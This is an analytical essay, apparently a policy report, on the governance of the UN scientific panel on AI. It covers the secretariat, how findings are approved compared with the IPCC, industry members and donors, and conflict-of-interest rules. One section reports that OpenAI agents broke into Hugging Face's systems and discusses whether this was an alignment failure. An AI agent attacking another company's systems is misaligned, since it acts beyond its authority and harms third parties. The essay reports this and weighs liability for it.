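The assumption that countries should adopt AI comes largely from governments. They wrote it into the Dialogue's purpose, and the G77 and China asked the Panel in June how to widen access, not whether to. This is close to what Bachrach and Baratz described, except that here the countries most at risk of dependence helped set the limits. The Panel could still examine this assumption without prescribing anything, by comparing places that restricted AI in schools or public services with similar places that did not.

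### The secretariat

The Panel's members have other jobs and held more than 60 online meetings before July. People in that position depend on staff to propose dates, prepare papers and turn notes into drafts, and each task gives the staff some control over what the members discuss.

Oweke, who negotiated for the G77 and China, writes that states were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. They wanted to draw on UN agencies with AI expertise and limit them all to administration and logistics. One reason was that these agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and sometimes lobby governments or interpret rules to suit themselves. But according to the UN's website for the Panel, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat.

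The arrangement does not break the resolution, which asks the Secretary-General to organise support from across the UN system and does not mention the office. It does seem to go against what governments intended, if Oweke's account is right, though he represented only one side in the talks. The staff list in the preliminary report suggests a compromise:

| Task | Staff | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
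| Coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications | 9 | The digital technology office |
| Editing and help with drafting | 3 | United Nations University |
| Rapporteurs | 9 | UNESCO (3), ITU (2), the UN human rights office (2), the UN's industrial development agency (1) and its peacekeeping department (1) |

None of the listed drafters or rapporteurs therefore come from the office that states distrusted. But that office manages the calendar and raises the money, so it can affect which meetings take place and which projects the Panel can afford.

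The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the science and gives substantive help only when the Panel asks for it. It also says that the three people who help with drafting answer to the Panel on content, and to their university only on administrative matters. Ressa told the Assembly that support staff have "clear and limited roles". Panel members also promise to take no instructions from any source, which would include the UN's own officials.

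These are good rules, but outsiders have to trust that most of them are followed. Substantive help "as requested" goes beyond the administrative role that Oweke describes, and tired members may request a lot of it. The drafting staff must share what they produce with the secretariat, so officials may see the text early even if they cannot change it. The promise that the three drafting staff will answer to the Panel on content does not mention the nine rapporteurs, most of whom work for agencies with their own AI programmes. An ITU official could honestly believe that a problem calls for more work by the ITU. The Panel could reduce suspicion by publishing the rapporteurs' duties and recording which topics and passages the staff first proposed.

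## Who approves the findings: government review, expert consensus and dissent

Governments approve the final text of the IPCC summary that most officials read. The 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI approve their own reports. For the *International AI Safety Report*, independent writers decide the final text after hearing from experts whom governments have nominated.

| Step | IPCC summary | The Panel's preliminary report | *International AI Safety Report* |
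|---|---|---|---|
| What enters | Scientists' summary of their own longer report | Members' synthesis of existing research | Writers' synthesis of existing research |
| Who may change it | Governments, sentence by sentence, with the authors present | Any member may challenge the wording | The writers, after comments from nominees and other reviewers |
| Who can block it | Any government | No single member | No government; the chair has final responsibility |
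| What the reader sees | Agreed text, rarely with a sign of who objected | Agreed text, plus a statement of dissent if a member refuses to sign off | The writers' text, which can note dissenting views |

These differences matter most for findings that embarrass a government, since nobody spends a night arguing over a sentence that everyone likes.

### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

The IPCC's authors write a long report and then a short summary for policymakers, revising the drafts after governments comment on them. Delegates and authors then meet to go through the summary. Governments agree each sentence by consensus, as *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) describes. One determined government can therefore hold up a sentence until the others change it or drop it.

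The delegates do not edit the long report, but its authors have to make it consistent with the approved summary, so governments can affect it indirectly. For the 2014 report on cutting emissions, the IPCC issued a list of the necessary changes, which anyone can check.

The 2014 summary is also the best-known case of governments cutting a finding. Delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin that April, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). The draft contained graphs that sorted countries into four income groups. One graph showed emissions from upper-middle-income countries, such as China and Brazil, rising steeply between 2000 and 2010. This rise drove the worldwide increase, according to the Center for American Progress, a US think tank.

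Participants in the closed session said many developing countries objected to the income groups, according to Business Insider's *We're Probably Doomed On Climate Because Developed Countries Can't Stop Sniping*. UN climate talks divided countries only into developed and developing. Rich countries wanted to abandon this division so that China and other fast-growing economies would face stricter cuts. Diego Pacheco, the head of Bolivia's delegation, said developing countries worried that the graphs would help industrialised countries reopen the question of who should carry the burden.

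The delegates left the graphs out. RealClimate (2014), a blog by climate scientists, blamed intervention by some governments, but pointed out that the graphs remained in the chapters and in a longer technical summary, which governments could not change.

Pacheco's objection was reasonable, because no way of grouping countries is neutral. A graph of emissions per person, or of all emissions since 1850, would have made different countries stand out. But the summary omitted the original graph rather than adding a second one for comparison, so readers missed a pattern that any negotiator would have wanted to know about.

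Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, was much harsher. He wrote to the organisers afterwards that governments had deleted almost three-quarters of the draft text on his subject, because they would approve only text that made none of them uncomfortable. In his view, the IPCC had sacrificed scientific integrity for political credibility. Steve Rayner, an Oxford researcher who had worked on three earlier assessments, was less shocked and described the IPCC's work as a blend of science and politics.

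Governments can also shape a summary without disputing any fact. In March 2023 they approved a report that drew together several earlier ones. Much of the draft came word for word from those reports, so delegates mainly had to agree on which messages were most critical, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023). Finland tried to include a line calling fossil fuels the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia resisted and the line did not appear, as journalist Ajit Niranjan recounted in EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

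### Measuring what approval does to a text

Stories like these come from the worst moments of long meetings. To find out what approval usually does, Mach and colleagues compared summaries before and after governments revised them, using several measures of readability, and followed one summary through every stage of revision.

Government approval made some IPCC summaries easier to read but did not help others. Overall, they were as readable as other professionally edited summaries. In the summary that the researchers followed throughout, most of the changes linked to governments came before the final meeting, while the authors were answering written comments. Those changes mainly improved clarity, rigour and explanation. Changes made in the meeting had more to do with policy relevance, fuller lists of examples and nuances in expert judgement. The final summaries were often a little longer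 than the first drafts but clearer, according to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*.

This is good evidence that governments' changes mostly do not damage the science. It is weaker evidence about the cases that worry critics, because a count of revisions gives a clearer verb the same weight as a missing graph. A summary can improve in many places and still lose its most important finding. Chris Field, who co-wrote the study and called the approval process "a little jewel", had also co-chaired the IPCC group that produced one of the summaries. He knows the process better than most of its critics do, but he is not a detached judge of it.

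If governments make most of their helpful changes through written comments, other bodies could invite those comments and skip the meeting where any government can block a sentence.

### How the Panel's members sign off

No government approves the Panel's text. Guterres told reporters that governments received the preliminary report on 1 July 2026, the same day it became public, according to the UN transcript of the briefing.

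Any Panel member can challenge the wording, add evidence or register that they cannot support a passage. When the members met in Madrid in April, they also considered what would happen if one member's strong disagreement with a conclusion held up the whole report. In June, Bengio told the General Assembly what they had decided, according to UN Transcripts. At the end of the writing period, each member had time to read the complete text and then gave a "go" or a "no-go". A "no-go" would not stop publication, but the disagreement would appear at the end of the report.

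Nobody used this option. Bengio told the Assembly that the members had managed to negotiate instead, and that the option remains open for later reports.

The rule against individual vetoes is a clear advantage over the IPCC's procedure. If the Russian or an American member objects to a paragraph, the other 39 can still publish it. The rule also protects the objector, who need not choose between blocking everyone's work and appearing to agree with it.

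The absence of dissent is harder to interpret. The members may have agreed, or they may have deleted or softened whatever divided them before the final reading, leaving little to object to. Because a "no-go" applies to the whole report, a member with a small but serious objection, such as to two sentences about open-source models, would probably let the report pass, particularly at the end of drafting that, by Ressa's account, took about a month and a half.

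Ressa told the Assembly that when a member cannot support a passage, "that dissent stays visible". The published report does not record such dissent, though it may be visible to the other members. A signed note on a single paragraph would be easier for the objector than a "no-go" and would give readers more information.

### A floor or a midpoint?

Ressa warned the Assembly that forty scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She said governments should therefore treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She repeated this to reporters in July and called the report "the minimum we all agree on".

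Her remark is a useful warning to ministers who might mistake a cautious sentence for a reassuring one. But the procedure Bengio described does not quite produce a floor that every member accepts. He said that seeking consensus sometimes meant writing about things on which "a sufficient majority" agreed. In its report's disclaimer, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI claims only a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. It also describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous".

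If a majority was enough for some statements, a few members may think a danger is less serious than stated in the report, while others think it is more serious. The report would then be closer to the middle of the members' views than to the minimum they all accept. This matters to a government deciding how much to spend on precautions. If all 40 members think a danger is at least as serious as stated, the government should probably plan for something worse, but it has less reason to do so if 25 think the danger is serious and 15 think it is exaggerated.

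Ressa's reasoning should also apply to claims about AI's benefits. If contested claims need more evidence, the members will also have trimmed the boldest claims about AI curing diseases or teaching children. Governments that want more attention to benefits could argue with as much justification that the report understates the Panel's hopes for AI.

Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel understated its disagreements, even though it says its job includes documenting where scientists disagree. They argue that 40 experts from many disciplines and regions can be expected to disagree, and that showing this disagreement is much of what makes an independent panel valuable. They want the Panel to publish the threshold for consensus, explain how it treats minority positions, and set out competing views with the basis for each. They also ask for meeting summaries and standard terms for how confident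 members are in each finding.

The criticism is partly fair, but the report does cover disagreement among researchers outside the Panel. In its section on gaps in the evidence, for example, the members write that forecasts of AI's economic effects differ because economists make different assumptions about how fast firms will adopt it and what new tasks it will create. This presents the dispute well because the reader learns what would settle it.

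The members are less open about their own differences. They write in the executive summary that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but not how likely they think this is or whether some of them think it far-fetched. "May" can cover a chance of one in three or one in ten thousand, and a minister could reasonably want to know which the members meant and whether they all meant the same thing.

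If the Panel published every argument, members might stop changing their minds because their first opinions would be on record, and a scientist from an authoritarian country might stay silent. The Panel could avoid most of these problems by publishing anonymous totals instead, such as 31 members with high confidence in a finding, six with low confidence and three who did not feel qualified to judge. Collecting the ratings would take an afternoon with an online form, and the totals would show whether Ressa's term "floor" is accurate.

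### The International AI Safety Report: nominees advise, writers decide

The UK commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Governments can give input during drafting but have no power over the text.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how the second edition, published in February 2026, was written. A team of more than 30 writers produced early drafts, which outside specialists reviewed. The writers then sent a consolidated draft to three groups: an Expert Advisory Panel of people nominated by governments and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The panel's nominees gave only technical feedback. The writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate". They jointly had full discretion over the content, and Bengio, as chair, had ultimate responsibility.

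The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) summarises the principles behind this as openness of process, transparency, inclusion of diverse expertise and evaluation based on evidence. The writers should acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and present the debate objectively. Everyone involved should work towards consensus, but the report can include any dissenting views that remain.

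At least one government's nominee has used this right. The Irish representative recorded a concern that the general tone of the interim report of May 2024 was "excessively negative". The dissent was brief and did not identify a wrong finding, but it served its purpose because the writers kept their text and readers could compare it with Ireland's opinion. At the IPCC, the same complaint might have led to a day of negotiation over wording.

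Twenty-nine countries nominated someone for the 2026 edition:

- **Africa:** Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda
- **The Americas:** Brazil, Canada, Chile and Mexico
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
- **Europe:** France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom
- **The Middle East and Türkiye:** Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates

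The EU, the OECD and the UN also nominated people. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back this one, as Bengio confirmed. Russia is also missing. Nominating an adviser is only modest support, since the report does not claim to represent any government's views. Still, China's participation in an assessment run from Britain and Canada is notable, given that the United States stayed out.

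This model gives governments that were not invited little reason to feel bound by the result. The UK set the procedures alone and drew mainly on the countries it had invited to Bletchley. Three African countries took part, and no Caribbean ones. The model also depends heavily on one person, the chair. Giving the chair the final word can make a report coherent and quick to produce, but the rules offer little reassurance to a government that distrusts Bengio's views on AI risk.

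He also co-chairs the Panel, and two other Panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 report. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two assessments does not show that two independent groups reached the same answer.

### The Oxford proposal: states may add footnotes

Before the Assembly created the Panel, two groups of researchers proposed ways to involve governments without giving each one a veto. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended a council of 40 states, which the General Assembly would elect for three-year terms. A separate committee of 15 to 20 experts without direct ties to government or industry would write the annual report.

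The experts' text would be the default. A state on the council could add a footnote recording its dissent without anyone's permission, or propose new wording, which would need the support of two-thirds of the council. The council would then approve the final report by consensus if possible and otherwise by two-thirds. Morse and colleagues compare this procedure to states signing a treaty with reservations about particular paragraphs. They chose it over the IPCC's consensus rule because an annual report on a fast-moving technology cannot wait for everyone to agree.

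In Berlin, a footnote would have let Bolivia explain why it thought the income groups were unfair, and the graph would have stayed. Readers would also have known which governments objected and why. A government that must sign its objection may think harder about whether the objection is sound. Some would still sign weak objections, and 60 footnotes from ministries defending their national champions would make a report tedious to read but not misleading.

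The power to amend is riskier. Amending takes a two-thirds majority, or 27 of 40 votes. If the G77 and China held seats in proportion to their share of the UN's members, they would have about 28, enough to rewrite the experts' findings without any other state's support. The proposal reserves some seats for each region and encourages the election of leading AI countries. This might reduce the bloc's seats, but it isn't guaranteed to.

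Final approval creates the opposite problem. Fourteen states could withhold it and demand softer wording in exchange for their votes, even though they are too few to pass an amendment. The footnotes would work better if states could neither amend the report nor withhold approval. Morse and colleagues expect states that have approved a report to give it more publicity and influence, so removing the vote would probably reduce both, but the experts' text would then really be the default.

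### The Carnegie proposal: separate the politics from the science

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, concluded that no single body could do everything. A report that satisfies every government has to cover many subjects and leave time for negotiation, while a report on the most advanced AI has to be quick and technical and discuss uncertain futures. The paper was published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and grew out of a workshop that Carnegie held with Oxford researchers.

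They therefore recommended two reports. The UN would run a process like the IPCC's, in which scientists and governments together assess a broad range of risks and benefits over several years. Another organisation would publish a narrower report on advanced AI at least once a year, and independent academics would control it. Governments might endorse the questions for that report but would have no say in the answers. The UN could formally request the independent report and use it as evidence, but neither report would have to wait for the other.

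The UN instead set up an annual, scientist-led panel with a broad remit, close to what Pouget and colleagues had advised against. They feared that such a panel would dilute the treatment of AI's risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The *International AI Safety Report* has continued, and in 2026 it narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the Panel. There are now two independent reports on AI, but none that governments have negotiated.

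This may be less of a loss than the proposal implies. An IPCC cycle takes five to seven years, and a negotiated summary of AI's capabilities in 2026 would be out of date by 2031. Ressa told reporters in July that the Panel's figures ran to May, and that May already felt like a while ago. Pouget and colleagues acknowledged that the IPCC model might be too ambitious, and that similar bodies had failed to match its influence. Their division makes more sense for questions that change slowly, such as how to measure the energy use of data centres, than for the abilities of the latest models.

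### Does approval make governments accept the findings?

Defenders of line-by-line approval usually argue that governments cannot easily disown a text they have agreed to. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN climate summit in 2009 that all the world's governments had approved the panel's latest report and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". Critics such as Stavins reply that this approval process makes the reports less credible.

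Ownership seems to matter less than Pachauri suggested. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on global warming of 1.5°C. Two months later, at climate talks in Poland, Kuwait, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States refused to let the conference "welcome" the report, even though they had agreed to every sentence of its summary. Approval may have made it harder for them to call the science false, but it didn't oblige them to accept its implications.

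Governments can also adopt a report they never approved. The Australian government's web page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) presents the report to Australians and names the scientist who represented the country. Ministers from India and the UK wrote forewords to the same edition. This support commits the governments to little, and it does not show that any of them changed a policy. But it suggests that a government will associate itself with a text if one of its experts has had a fair chance to comment on it.

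Government approval makes summaries less credible, but the damage is narrower than critics claim. The study by Mach and colleagues gives no reason to think that approval routinely makes summaries false, and the long reports keep most of what the summaries lose. The damage comes from what governments leave out, mainly on the subjects that divide them most. For AI, those subjects would include which countries control the technology. According to the Panel's report, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. If either government could veto a sentence, the final text might include only a vaguer statement, such as that computing power is "unevenly distributed".

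Requiring governments to approve the findings would also give a veto to the United States, which voted against appointing the Panel's members. The United States might use that veto, or it might not take part. If it didn't take part, the Panel would have let governments block its findings so that they would treat them as their own, without getting that commitment from the country that matters most.

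The UN already has a less demanding way to involve governments. Its scientific committee on the effects of atomic radiation has long relied on governments to supply data, request reports and review drafts, but they do not approve the reports. The General Assembly then acknowledges the final reports in a resolution. Pouget and colleagues doubted that this would work for AI, because radiation science is more stable and the committee avoids economic questions. Those differences are reasons to expect more disputes over AI, but not evidence that a veto would resolve disputes better than written comments.

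The Panel could use this procedure for its 2027 report by giving every government a few weeks to comment on a draft, then publishing the comments beside the members' replies. Large ministries would send more comments than small ones, so the members would need to judge each comment on its evidence, not on how many governments made the same point. A government could still complain that the Panel had ignored it, but anyone could look up what that government had asked for and why the members refused.

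## Industry: company employees, donors, evidence and conflict-of-interest rules

Companies can influence the Panel's reports even though they have no vote on them. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. One of the donors is a private fund financed with technology money, and much of what is known about the most advanced models comes from the firms that make them. In February 2026 Guterres promised that members would serve independently of any government, company or institution, according to *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*, a report by the Slovak news agency SITA. Members employed by companies can try to keep that promise, but outsiders need a way to check whether they do.

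### Company employees on the Panel

Eight members, or one in five, currently hold company posts, not counting Ressa's news site. Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya. The United Nations biographies show four more. Neznamov works for Sberbank, Román Orús is chief scientific officer of Multiverse Computing, Awa Bousso Dramé heads CoastGIS, and Tuka Alhanai is a university researcher and a founding partner at Ghamut, an AI services firm.

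Other members have founded AI businesses. Vukosi Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI, Piotr Sankowski co-founded MIM Solutions, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud. Their biographies do not mention whether they still own shares.

Resolution 79/325 does not bar company employees from the Panel. The EU (2025) set a stricter standard for the scientific panel that advises on its AI law. Those experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The four UN Panel members who work for the large American companies would not meet that standard. The EU has more reason to be strict, because its experts help to enforce a law against particular companies.

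The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* offered a middle course. Each working group of 15 to 20 members could have included up to three experts with industry ties, and a separate council would have advised on behalf of companies. Industry's share of the working groups could therefore have been about the same as its share of the actual Panel, but nobody from a company would have sat on the committee that wrote the annual report.

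Working for a company is a documented tie, but it does not show that the company influenced anything. On 21 September 2026, Barral, who works for Google, told reporters in New York that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Google would presumably welcome a calmer debate, but two of Barral's colleagues with different employers said much the same. Ressa, who works for no AI company, also criticised apocalyptic talk at the event, and Bengio, who has warned about catastrophic risks for years, saw a problem with "shouting very loudly". It would therefore be unfair to treat Barral's remark as Google's opinion.

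The Panel released its first thematic brief that day, on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face's systems. No member's biography lists a post at OpenAI, so apparently nobody was judging their own employer. But Barral and Nickel work for Google DeepMind and Meta, which compete with OpenAI and could gain from a damaging account of it. A rule that kept members away only from passages about their own employer would not cover this conflict. Extending the rule to direct competitors would keep Barral and Nickel from drafting anything about a rival's model, though they could still answer technical questions in writing.

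### Donors to the Panel and to its members

The UN General Assembly gave the Panel no new budget. It asked the Secretary-General to provide staff support "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies, foundations and others to make voluntary contributions. As Tucker and colleagues observed in July, the preliminary report names the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors. The Omidyar Network is a philanthropic investor set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Chatham House had expected some money from technology firms, but none is on the list.

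The Panel named these donors without giving amounts or conditions, or separating cash from help in kind. Hardly anyone would object if the fund paid for a few flights from Kampala, but if it paid for half of the in-person meetings, governments would want to know whether the members could risk displeasing it. Under the resolution, donors' contributions are "made public in the interest of full transparency". Publishing the names may satisfy that wording, but it does not show how much the Panel depends on each donor.

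Tucker and colleagues rightly say that this is not evidence of capture. They recommend pooling the contributions so that nobody can match one donor's money to one piece of work. Pooling would protect the Panel from a donor who favours a particular subject, but it would help less against a donor who threatens to stop paying, unless the Panel had many other donors.

In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an investigation for the British newspaper Byline Times, reported that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". The article appeared four days after the brief on OpenAI's agents.

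Public records show some ties of this kind. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit laboratory working on safer AI. Its first backers in 2025 included Jaan Tallinn and the foundation Open Philanthropy. Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The Omidyar Network, the Panel's donor, invested in Ressa's news site Rappler in 2015 and gave its stake to Rappler's managers in 2018.

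It is much harder to tell how these ties would affect a report. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy have long paid for research on AI catastrophes, so a scientist who wanted to please them would emphasise those dangers. An investor in Anthropic might welcome criticism of OpenAI, or fear that it would lead to regulation of both companies. LawZero could attract more support if governments became worried about AI agents. But Bengio was warning about such risks in 2023, two years before LawZero existed, so his funders probably chose him for opinions he already held.

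None of this shows that anyone changed a finding. But a member's research funders can matter as much as their employer, and readers can't identify those funders from job titles alone. The UN's acknowledgement would be more useful if it came with the members' declarations of interest and a record of who stayed out of which discussions.

### Evidence from the companies under study

The Panel depends on companies most for its evidence. It can only assess existing research, and companies decide how much research on their unreleased models outsiders can see.

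The preliminary report warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. In their July critique, Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the report's own claims about what AI can do also rest heavily on evidence from developers or groups close to them. They cited benchmark scores and an estimate of how quickly the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling. They want the Panel to explain how it corrects for this reliance.

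In their brief on the Hugging Face incident, the Panel's 40 experts relied in part on a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the incident at OpenAI. The company first gave them two days on site and later invited them back, for a total of six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

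OpenAI announced longer assessments in November 2026, by METR and three other research groups, but it kept a good deal of control:

| Assessor | Terms of access |
|---|---|
| METR | "Agreed access", with a narrower scope than METR had proposed in October |
| Apollo Research | Four months inside OpenAI, which chooses the staff for interview and may withhold information |
| Transluce | Only models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
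| Goodfire | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, with no further definition |

Some of these limits are reasonable. A company should not hand out details that would help someone steal its model. It is harder to defend letting OpenAI choose the interviewees, since the engineer who objected to a launch may not be on the list. Mother Jones concluded that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say on so much. (Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which it disclosed.)

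In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the break-in was an ordinary failure of security and oversight by a company, but that the Panel, in the same brief, treated it mainly as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model pursued goals its makers did not want. They object to phrases such as "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail", which leave out the people who built and ran the system, and think the Panel should have paid more attention to legal liability.

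Tucker and colleagues have a point about emphasis. Describing an accident as a scientific puzzle makes it easier for the company responsible to present itself as another victim. But the Panel also wrote that the agents' behaviour followed from "deliberate corporate choices", and it discussed civil liability, including the difficulty of proving causation and deciding what counts as reasonable care. Tucker and colleagues go too far when they claim that the system did exactly what it was built to do. OpenAI presumably did not want its agents to attack another company, and a court could hold OpenAI liable without anyone learning why the agents did so.

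The brief's emphasis may reflect the available evidence more than any sympathy for OpenAI. Outside researchers had a huge amount of material on what the agents did. If they had seen as many budgets, staff emails and minutes of safety meetings, the brief might have covered management more. A company can influence a report through the evidence available to its writers, without speaking to any of them.

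The Panel cannot make companies release more information, but it could label its evidence to show whether a developer tested its own model, an outside group tested it on the developer's terms, or someone tested a public version without asking the developer. When the Panel has only a developer's own tests, it could also list the documents it would have needed to check the developer's claim.

### Executives' access to the rest of the UN

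Companies also reach the UN through channels unconnected to the Panel. On 8 July 2026, the day after the first Dialogue ended, the ITU planned to hold the first meeting of its AI for Good Global Commission in the same city. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, co-chairs it with Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda. The first members named included the heads of Amazon and Nvidia, the president of Microsoft, and co-founders of Anthropic and Cohere, according to Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission*. The list also included Estonia's president and policymakers from five other countries, but no one from a trade union or consumer group.

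Benioff said that the commission would start by strengthening AI infrastructure, speeding up AI's effects on health, education, food security and disaster response, and ensuring trust and safety. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia all sell AI infrastructure. Salesforce's chief scientist now sits on the Panel, and its chief executive heads the commission. The ITU helped review the Panel's candidates and supplies two of the Panel's rapporteurs. These connections are documented, but the commission has no authority over the Panel, and nobody has shown that the commission tried to influence a finding. The ITU has worked closely with industry for most of its history and has hundreds of companies as members.

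In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were due to brief the UN Security Council, alongside Bengio and the head of Hugging Face (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei and Sam Altman to brief UN Security Council on AI*). Experts and former government evaluators quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. A public briefing at least lets governments hear the argument and answer it. Small states are still at a disadvantage, because they cannot get an hour with Nvidia's chief executive whenever they want one, while the executives have the means to attend everything.

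Business groups also lobbied over the Panel's design. In comments on the first draft, CCIA (2025), a trade association of technology companies, called it "essential that the Panel include representatives from industry". It also wanted the text to specify that the Panel would build on existing research. ICC (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce, wanted the text to state explicitly that the Panel would not do new research, and questioned what identifying "model biases" meant in the draft.

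Business got much of what it asked for, since the final resolution limits the Panel to existing research and does not mention model biases. This does not prove that business caused the changes. Governments had already agreed in the Global Digital Compact that the Panel would draw on existing research networks, and many had their own reasons for wanting a modest body. The trade association did not get the industry representatives it wanted, because company employees sit on the Panel in a personal capacity.

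### How the disclosure rule changed

Diplomats first weakened and then strengthened the duty to disclose interests as they rewrote the resolution. The dates come from the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* page, and ICC and CCIA both reproduce the first draft.

| Text (2025) | Is disclosure compulsory? | What candidates disclose | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 19 March | Yes | Interests that may affect impartiality or independence | At nomination |
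| Revised draft, 4 June | No, only encouraged | "Actual, potential and perceived" conflicts of interest | At nomination and throughout the term |
| Revised draft, 24 June | Yes | "All conflicts of interest" | At nomination and throughout the term |
| Resolution, 26 August | Yes | "All conflicts of interest" | At nomination and throughout the term |

The 4 June draft of the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* made disclosure voluntary but extended it beyond the nomination, which was an improvement because people change jobs and buy shares. The 24 June draft of the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) made disclosure compulsory again and added that donations should be public. The drafts do not record which governments asked for these changes.

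The words "actual, potential and perceived" were removed on 24 June and never restored. The resolution still covers interests that "may affect" impartiality, so it probably includes potential conflicts, but whether it includes perceived ones is less clear. Suppose a professor advised a chip company three years ago and feels no loyalty to it. She could honestly decide that she has no conflict, while a rival government would think she did. A body that wants rivals to trust it therefore has to ask candidates about ties that would worry those rivals, even if the candidates see no conflict themselves.

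Nobody outside the process can see the answers on the forms, and the resolution does not require the UN to publish them. The UN does not explain in its FAQ who reads the forms, what counts as a serious conflict or when a member must step back. A government therefore knows from Savarese's biography that he works for Salesforce, but it does not know whether he owns Salesforce shares or helped draft the passages on AI agents, which the company sells.

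### Excluding an industry: the tobacco precedent

The tobacco industry's dealings with the World Health Organization (WHO) show what can happen when companies hide their influence. In 2000, a WHO-appointed committee chaired by the Swiss health official Thomas Zeltner reported that tobacco companies had spent years trying to weaken the WHO's work. The committee relied on the companies' own files, which lawsuits in the United States had forced them to release. It found that the companies had used institutes that looked independent to hide their role, encouraged other UN agencies to resist tobacco control, and paid consultants who also worked for the WHO.

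The companies could easily outspend the scientists. Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz (2000) used the same kind of files to study the companies' campaign against the WHO cancer agency's research on second-hand smoke. The research cost $2 million over ten years, while Philip Morris planned to spend $2 million in a single year to counter it and up to $4 million on its own studies.

Article 5.3 of the WHO's 2003 tobacco treaty requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Guidelines adopted in 2008 advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary and to do so openly. A 2023 index compiled by campaigners still found industry interference in all 90 countries it covered. But the rules give officials a legitimate reason to refuse meetings, and give journalists a standard for judging officials who accept them.

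The same rule would fit AI badly. Tobacco companies profit from a product that kills many of its users, so their interests conflict with public health almost everywhere. The Panel has to assess AI's benefits as well as its risks, and Microsoft's interest in a tool that detects eye disease may match patients' interests. A complete ban would also remove Tadesse, one of the few members who clearly work in Africa.

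The tobacco inquiry, however, weakens a common argument for including companies. The investigators learned the industry's secrets from documents that courts had forced it to release, not from tobacco employees on their committee. If governments want to know what AI companies are hiding, the power to demand documents would help more than giving company employees a few seats on the Panel. The Panel lacks that power, but the overseer Guterres has proposed could have it.

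### Disclosure and recusal at the climate panel

The IPCC chose to manage conflicts of interest instead of banning whole industries, and scientists from ExxonMobil have been among its authors. It had no conflict-of-interest policy until 2011. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC and recommended a strict policy for its leaders and authors. The review came after critics found errors in the IPCC's 2007 report, including a false claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. The *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, from a successor organisation called the InterAcademy Partnership, justifies such rules on the grounds that allegations of bias can undermine a report however competent its authors are.

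The IPCC's policy separates conflicts of interest, such as standing to make money from a carbon tax, from strong opinions, such as having long argued for one. It handles strong opinions by putting people who disagree on the same team. To identify conflicts, it has authors disclose their interests before appointment and update the disclosures later, and a committee advises on difficult cases. The IPCC can keep someone with a conflict if their contribution is unique and the conflict is manageable, but it must then make the conflict public.

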